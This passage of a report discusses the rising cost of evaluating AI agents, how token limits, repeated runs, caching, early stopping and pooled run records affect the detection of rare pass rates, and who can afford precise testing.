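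*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, used one run per model, as the earlier OSWorld had. It suggests that OSWorld's developers chose a single run because a run could cost thousands of dollars and more than 300 independent tasks would keep the total score stable. That reasoning holds for the average score but not for the pass rates of individual tasks.

### Falling prices and rising bills

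*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens they used by the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the model with the record score rose between threefold and 18-fold a year.

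Both can be true because a new record may need a larger model or much longer reasoning. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement in the score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

The fall in price is better established for short questions than for agents. Prices fell by an estimated factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but its interval, from 0.7 to 32, includes the possibility of no fall. The evidence for rising frontier costs is also thin, because only five to seven models on each benchmark had set a record. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant.

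If both trends continue, an evaluator with a fixed budget will measure the newest model least precisely. Suppose $5,500 per task is now enough to detect a pass rate as low as 0.1%. If the frontier model's cost per run rises between threefold and 18-fold, the lowest detectable rate on next year's best model will be 0.3% to 1.8% for the same money. On a cheaper model that matches today's performance, it will be 0.01% to 0.02%. Evaluators also tend to give the strongest models the hardest tasks, which take the longest runs, so the gap could be larger.

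Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that this gap makes it hard to prepare for new capabilities. Thorough and timely testing may cost millions of dollars a year, but the capabilities it would reveal soon become cheap for many people to use. Without such testing, society may learn of a capability only when it is already widespread.

Small pass rates make this problem worse. Suppose an agent completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 runs on average, and each run costs $10. A success then costs $10,000 on average, and a test with a 95% chance of seeing at least one costs about $30,000. An evaluator who spends $300 on 30 runs has a 97% chance of seeing none. If the price of a run falls tenfold each year, a success will cost a user an average of $1,000 after one year and $100 after two.

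Cottier estimates that prices fall by anywhere from ninefold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to counting the cost of a whole benchmark, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use, instead of the price per token. But they also found that prices fell fastest for the most capable models, by about 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. This supports Cottier's point that new capabilities don't stay expensive for long.

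Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a similar decline in cost, five- to tenfold a year. It responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making longer outputs useful, which leaves users with a lasting cost every time they run the model. Epoch AI offers a counterexample. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost about a third as much in total, despite a higher price per token. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

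Epoch AI says the fall in prices could slow because very small models may be unable to act as capable agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and may do unusually well on benchmarks. A cheap model that matches an older one's average score might therefore not match its one-in-1,000 success rate on a hard task, so Cottier's argument is weaker for rare successes than for capabilities that a model shows reliably.

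If evaluators wait for prices to fall, they can measure an old capability more precisely, but too late to inform the decision about releasing the original model. They also face the high price again with each new frontier model.

### More attempts or longer attempts

An evaluator can spend a fixed budget on many short runs or a few long ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular studied longer runs on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per run. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have seen no successes on those tasks, and might still have seen none after spending the savings on more runs.

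The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 a run, establishing that the pass rate on one task is below 1% costs $3,000, and establishing that it is below 0.1% costs $30,000. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

Irregular proposes comparing limits by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs c on average and passes with probability p, the cost per success is c/p. A 95% chance of seeing at least one pass costs about 3c/p, so the limit with the lowest cost per success also makes rare passes cheapest to detect. For example, if a task has a pass rate of 0.2% in $1 runs and 4% in $10 runs, the short runs cost $500 per success and about $1,500 to detect the ability, while the long runs cost $250 per success and about $750 to detect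 it.

AISI found that cost per success first falls as the limit rises, because more runs finish, and later rises as agents use tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. If no run succeeds, the measure is undefined, and the evaluator has to choose a limit based on easier tasks. That limit may be too low for the hard ones.

AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that, across cybersecurity and software tasks, the tokens needed for a success grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. In a separate study of two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

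Whether one long run or many short runs will solve more tasks depends on how success rates vary across tasks, as well as on the average. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. One long run uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If every task has a 5% pass rate in short runs, 25 of them have a 72% chance of at least one success, well above the 30% for one long run. But if the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, 25 short runs per task still solve only 5% of the tasks.

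In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Solved by one long run | Solved by at least one of ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten short runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
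| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Short runs helped most on questions that a model can answer without working in an environment. On the other three benchmarks, long runs did better until the total budget was large enough for each short run to make real progress. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

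The FrontierMath result is weak evidence because the subset had only 12 problems. Its gain of 2.8 points amounts to two of the 72 combinations of model and problem. McFadyen and colleagues also had only ten runs per problem, so each pass@10 result is a single pass or fail.

In this study, a single attempt could include up to 999 submitted answers, and in half the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. The results therefore aren't comparable with pass rates for a single answer, and each run has many more chances to produce a false pass.

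Longer runs are worth their price only on some benchmarks. Raising the token limit on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points, so an evaluator would learn more by spending the money on repeats. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. The limit can also affect rankings. *FrontierCS 2* found that the leading agent changed with the spending limit per run.

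### Ways to save

*Prompt caching* is the safest way to save money. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* were input. The provider can store its processing of earlier text and charge less for reusing it. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a test of whether agents ask for information they will need later, caching cut the project's bill from about $3,550 to $1,730. The model receives the same text either way, so caching doesn't bias the pass rate. A saving of that size roughly halves the smallest rate that an evaluator can afford to detect.

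Some researchers use subscriptions instead of paying per token. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasting agents on past news, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through plans that cost about $220 a month. The paper suggests that paying per token might have cost ten times as much. But subscriptions have usage limits, so they suit a few long runs better than thousands of repeats.

Stopping runs early saves less and can distort small pass rates. Shi and colleagues trained one program to recognise runs that will succeed and another to recognise runs that will fail, using records from other agents on the same benchmark. The evaluator stops a run when either program's confidence is high enough and records that program's prediction as the result. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed the average agent's score by 1.1 points. The ranking of 16 agents stayed almost the same.

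Of the runs stopped early as successes, 6.1% would have failed, and of those stopped as failures, 3.3% would have passed. Across all runs, this works out to about 1.2% false passes and 0.5% false failures. These errors partly cancel in an average score, but they would hide a pass rate of 0.1%. The rare successes on a hard task may also look like failures until late in the run.

An evaluator could correct for the false failures by letting a random tenth of the runs marked as failures continue and counting each pass among them ten times. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisy if most of the rare passes come from those runs. The evaluator would also have to let the predicted successes finish, which reduces the saving.

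Using fewer problems can save much more when the aim is to rank models. According to the Hugging Face article, researchers have cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agents, the best general method cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It keeps the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, because these separate the agents best, so it discards tasks with small pass rates. An evaluator who wants to measure small pass rates would do better to drop the easy tasks and spend the savings on the hard ones, as adaptive sampling does.

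If caching, early stopping and smaller benchmarks all achieved their full savings, they would cut the cost of evaluating an agent by a factor of about ten. That would only lower the detectable pass rate from 1% to 0.1%, and two of the three methods can remove or hide the rare passes.

Published run data can save money without that problem. If ten groups each run an agent 30 times on a task and every run fails, each group alone can conclude that the pass rate is below about 10%, but by pooling their runs they can conclude that it is below 1%. The EvalEval Coalition has developed a shared format for such data. The leaderboard's live *GAIA Benchmark* page lists each agent's cost and number of runs and has downloadable records, although its top entries have only one run each.

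Pooling results works only if everyone tested the same agent at the same settings. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced the DeepSeek R1 model with a newer version under the same name. Another service could send successive requests to copies of a model stored at different numerical precision. When an agent exceeded a provider's request limit, the software could record a wrong answer even though the model had not finished the task. Shared records therefore need to include the scores, the exact model version, the scaffold, the settings and any errors.

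### Who can afford fine resolution

Developers have the clearest advantage because they pay what their own computing costs rather than list prices, and they can test a model before anyone outside has access to it. Outside evaluators depend on grants, public money or free credits from the companies they are testing. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to evaluate its models. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest customer tier, and larger tests needed special approval. At $1.84 a run, $5,000 buys about 2,700 runs, which is too few to show that the pass rate on a single task is below 0.1%.

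A government body can afford more runs, but its budget is still limited. McFadyen and colleagues used results from 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with five runs per task. At about $10 a run, those runs would cost roughly $3,600 per model. Bounding the rate on every task below 1% would cost about $213,000 per model, and below 0.1% about $2.1 million. Commercial testing firms can also afford large evaluations, but Gundlach and colleagues note that these firms publish only some of their data.

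Outsiders can still catch large errors cheaply. Suppose a developer reports a pass rate of 0.1% on a dangerous task and the true rate is 2%. An outside evaluator who pays $276 for 150 runs has about an 80% chance of seeing at least two passes. If the developer were right, the chance would be about 1%. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a pass and cost $5,500, and detecting a small understatement is even harder.

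Access to a developer's run records would let outsiders check precise measurements without paying for them again. They could verify the number of runs, regrade the passes and repeat a random selection of the runs. Records can also reveal faults that more sampling would only repeat. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing customer-service agents before they analyzed the records and found that the scaffold contained examples from the test.
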